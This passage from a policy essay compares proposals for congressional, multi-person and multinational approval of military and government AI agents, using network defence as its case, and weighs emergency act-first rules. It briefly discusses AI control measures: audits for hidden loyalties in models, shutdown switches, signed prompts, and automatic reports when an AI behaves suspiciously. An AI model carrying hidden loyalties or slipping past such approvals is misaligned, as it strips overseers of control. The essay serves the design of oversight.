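
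Under this part of the bill, the weapon stays illegal unless Congress acts, so either chamber can block it by a simple majority. This avoids the two-thirds problem that *INS v. Chadha* created for emergency powers. A nuclear weapons expert quoted by Responsible Statecraft praised the mechanism, and Klare called the bill "ambitious".

The bill's drafting has some weak points. It requires the resolution to name the system and its missions, but its prescribed wording approves only "the autonomous weapon system described in the request". The details belong in a classified annex to that request, so the public might not learn what Congress had approved. The secretary can also ask for approval of a whole category of weapons at once. The secretary must report substantial modifications to the excepted weapons, but the three-year approvals have no rule about a new model or new software.

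Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced her bill and planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence bill with AI rules that mostly follow a proposal from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The rules would require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selects targets, and a database of failures and near misses. They would also put the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

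According to the association, the committee's rules set standards for weapons and leave the department to approve each one. The rules also depend heavily on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two thirds. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed only in committee.

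### More approvers for bigger decisions

Congress is too slow to approve a system's day-to-day actions. Two reports from April 2025 examine who should approve the largest decisions while a system is running.

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups starts from the principle that no single person should direct enough military AI to seize power. Several people would have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, and larger changes of strategy would need more approvers. Projects would also need more sign-off as they use more computing power. The threshold for a large group of weapons would have to be fairly low, because past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as the report notes.

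Computing power is an attractive measure because a data centre can meter it without understanding the task. It works well for large planning efforts, such as designing a new weapon or a political strategy, but badly for short destructive commands, such as deleting a ministry's backups, because they take almost no computing.

Adding approvers also fails if the system secretly obeys one of them. Forethought therefore recommends that independent experts check the model, its training data and its training code for hidden loyalties, and that armies buy AI from several suppliers. Forethought's later article *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* also proposes software that confines weapons to a set area, and automatic reports to a court or a congressional committee when an AI behaves suspiciously.

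*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on more than 100 interviews about how the United States might run a national AI project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, suggest dividing decisions by urgency. A small group of operators or security officials could make some decisions in real time, within narrow limits, and would escalate the rest to someone with more democratic accountability. The idea comes partly from nuclear command, where some commanders hold authority delegated in advance. The report leaves open which decisions should be escalated and how many people should independently approve a major one.

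Harris and Harris also think a national project would need some way to validate the prompts it gives its most dangerous models, though they do not propose one. The other proposals mostly pass over this problem. A nuclear crew chooses roughly where to aim and whether to launch, so a code can authenticate the order fairly completely, but an AI system takes its orders as a prompt, which can be any text.

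If the three keyholders digitally signed a prompt, the system could confirm who had approved it and that nobody had altered it since. But the signature would not show what the system will do with the prompt, which may depend on the model and on the files, logs and web pages it reads along the way. Agents also write prompts for other agents, so if the keyholders signed one order and 10,000 agents broke it into tasks, almost all the instructions would be unsigned. It would help to make orders more like launch orders, with fixed fields for the target, the permitted method and the deadline. The system would lose some of the flexibility that makes it useful, but that loss is easier to accept for disabling a foreign server than for reading a log.

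Harris and Harris would also tighten controls as models improve. For instance, they would not let anyone on the project question a model alone if it is rated highly persuasive. In 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested a board that would approve new models and wider permissions for systems already in use.

A third approach spreads approval among countries. The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for a multinational AGI project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), which he describes as work in progress. Deploying a model would count as a major decision and require two thirds of the votes. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founding countries would share 15 percent, and the rest would go to countries and companies outside the founding group.

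If every share carried a vote, the United States could block any deployment but could not approve one alone. Even with all eight other founders, it would have only 67 percent of the vote, barely enough to approve one. But companies may buy shares and may not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent set aside for later members, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent, and could approve a deployment by itself. MacAskill's summary prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders (six of the nine) to agree, but the treaty text in the appendix omits that condition.

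The treaty does not provide for votes on individual uses after deployment. It relies on other controls, such as splitting the encrypted model among the founders so that six of them would have to agree to unlock it, and giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres.

### The network mandate under each proposal

The table shows how these proposals would apply to the mandate to defend government networks, assuming for the two Senate bills that the networks belong to the Defense Department.

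| Proposal | Who approves the deployment | What needs fresh consent afterwards | If the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Congress and the president, if Congress designates network defence as a protected use | Nothing, unless the statute adds a requirement | A new statute, unless the old one permits the change |
| Slotkin's bill | Nobody outside the department | Nothing | No rule, except for autonomous weapons |
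| Gillibrand's bill | A senior defence official, for actions on outside systems | Nothing or all 20,000 outside actions a day, depending on the reading | No clear rule for high-consequence uses |
| Forethought's coup report | Several people, if the work is large enough | Changes of strategy and heavy use of computing power | Audits for hidden loyalties |
| Harris and Harris | Not settled | Anything outside the narrow limits for urgent decisions | Tighter controls on more capable models |
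| MacAskill's draft treaty | Countries with two thirds of the votes | Nothing | A new vote |

The uncertainty about Gillibrand's bill comes from its policy that AI "may not substitute for accountable human judgment" in decisions about high-consequence uses. On a strict reading, a person would have to judge each of the 20,000 outside actions, which would take about 208 reviewers at five minutes an action. But the bill then requires only a named decision-maker, or a chain of them, for each application. The department would have good reason to prefer this looser reading, under which one officer could be accountable for all 20,000 actions.

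The bills also differ on searches of data about people. Intrusion detection involves monitoring everyone's accounts for odd behaviour, which Slotkin's bill might prohibit because it requires an individual legal basis. Gillibrand's bill exempts cybersecurity work on the department's own networks. This exemption protects ordinary network defence, but it would also help an official who disguised a search for a journalist's sources as a search for intruders. Her bill prohibits using AI against people solely because of constitutionally protected activity, but the official could avoid that prohibition by giving another reason.

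O'Keefe's plan, Gillibrand's bill, the draft treaty and the waivers in Slotkin's bill all rely on a standing authorization once somebody has approved the deployment. Gillibrand's bill gives autonomous weapons a three-year approval. An approval of that length would cover 219,000 hard-to-reverse actions by the network agents. The two 2025 reports call for further consent during operation but don't specify when. O'Keefe's plan has the most flexibility to specify this, because Congress can attach almost any condition to a statute, including consent for particular acts.

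### Combining the limits

No single limit is enough, so the table combines the deployment vote with limits from earlier cases and shows how much each one is estimated to slow operations.

| Gap | Limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the executive has agreed to use the system | All three keyholders approve the deployment, its purpose and its users | Weeks or months before the start |
| One approval covers years of work | The mandate ends after 30 days or 6,000 hard-to-reverse actions, unless all three renew it | None, if they vote in time |
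| A new model works under an old approval | New versions that pass agreed tests can start at once, but new abilities need a vote | None for the old work; weeks for new abilities |
| Agents choose which outside machines to watch | Keyholders approve the rules, agents record their evidence and auditors check every choice | Seconds |
| Agents do lasting harm that no keyholder saw coming | All three approve each hard-to-reverse act, or a plan that lists them | An hour or more |
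| Operators redefine a term such as "attack" | A vote on every change of definition | Days |

Under these rules, all but 200 of the 2 million daily actions would go ahead without waiting for a person. If each of those 200 took an hour to review, each of the three keyholders would need 25 reviewers a day, or about 35 full-time staff to cover weekends as well. Together they would need about 105 people, plus extra staff for holidays and busy periods.

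Some harmful actions would still go ahead without the keyholders' consent. Disconnecting the ambulance server, for example, is easy to reverse, so it would not need their consent unless they had put the server on a list of services that require it.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

Some emergencies require action in less than an hour. Gillibrand's 48-hour exception, Britain's urgent warrants and Germany's deployment law all let officials act first and seek approval or give notice later. A mandate could let an AGI do the same, but the keyholders would have to decide in advance which actions qualify.

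A rough calculation helps with that choice. Let q be the chance that a proposed action is a mistake, H the harm if it is, p the share of mistakes that reviewers catch, and W the harm done by waiting for them. Acting at once has an expected cost of qH. Asking first costs W + (1 − p)qH, because the reviewers miss some mistakes. So acting first is better when

W > pqH.

Suppose 5 percent of proposed actions are mistakes and reviewers catch half of them. If wrongly disconnecting a server does 10 units of harm, the agents should act before review whenever waiting would do more than 0.25 units of harm. If wrongly wiping the only copy of some records does 1,000 units, the threshold is 25. Disconnection therefore belongs on the emergency list and wiping mostly does not, even though both may stop the same intruder.

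The formula leaves out the harm of refusing good actions. Including it would favour acting first slightly more often. If tired reviewers catch only 10 percent of mistakes, the threshold for wiping falls from 25 to 5, so poor reviewing seems to justify more emergency powers. A government could cite its own neglect of the reviewers as a reason to bypass them. The better response is to fix the reviewing. Operators under attack will tend to overestimate W, which is another reason for the keyholders to define emergencies beforehand.

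Ratification, or approval after the fact, needs a much shorter deadline than the laws set for human officials. In 48 hours the agents would take 400 hard-to-reverse actions at their normal pace and 4,000 at ten times that pace. With a two-hour deadline, the figures fall to about 17 and 167. The mandate could also require the agents to stop once 20 such actions await ratification. During a major attack they would reach that limit in about 14 minutes, so the keyholders' reviewers would have to start almost immediately.

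Silence from the keyholders should count as refusal. After a refusal, the agents would stop taking that kind of action and reverse what they could, the operators would inform anyone harmed, and the emergency power would stay suspended until the keyholders restored it. The keyholders should also ratify each action separately, because a single vote on "the response to Tuesday's attack" would hide a bad action among dozens of good ones.

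Even with these rules, ratification is a weaker check than consent. If the attack has failed, reviewers will tend to credit whatever the agents did, and refusing to ratify an action will not restore a wiped server. Reviewers should judge each action on what the agents knew at the time, and auditors should later re-examine a sample. The emergency route can also become routine. In Britain, nearly one in five hacking warrants has been issued that way. One safeguard would be to send the whole mandate back to the keyholders if more than 5 percent of a month's hard-to-reverse actions (300 out of 6,000) had used the emergency route.

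### The cost of being slower than an attacker

Forethought's article on government deployment accepts that rules of this kind may slow adoption and treats this as a serious drawback, since "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". Requiring consent from three keyholders will sometimes make a country act later than a rival with no consent requirement.

For network defence, most of the delay would come from approving new models. Blocking, patching and disconnecting need no individual consent, so the agents could do them as fast as a rival's agents could. But if every new model needed a resolution on the timetable in Gillibrand's bill, members could take up to 30 days to introduce the resolution and a committee could keep it for another 20. Attackers could use a new model for seven weeks while the defenders waited for a vote. The combined design's rule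 for tested models avoids most of that wait.

Waiting for consent would be a bigger problem in offensive operations, where consent might take hours and an opening might last minutes. Attackers could also learn which responses need a vote and time their attacks for a holiday. Having deputies and reviewers on call would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. A government might reasonably accept missing a few chances to disable a foreign server, because a mistaken attack could hit a hospital or start a conflict. But it should make that choice openly when it writes the mandate, or the operators will make it under pressure during the first serious attack.
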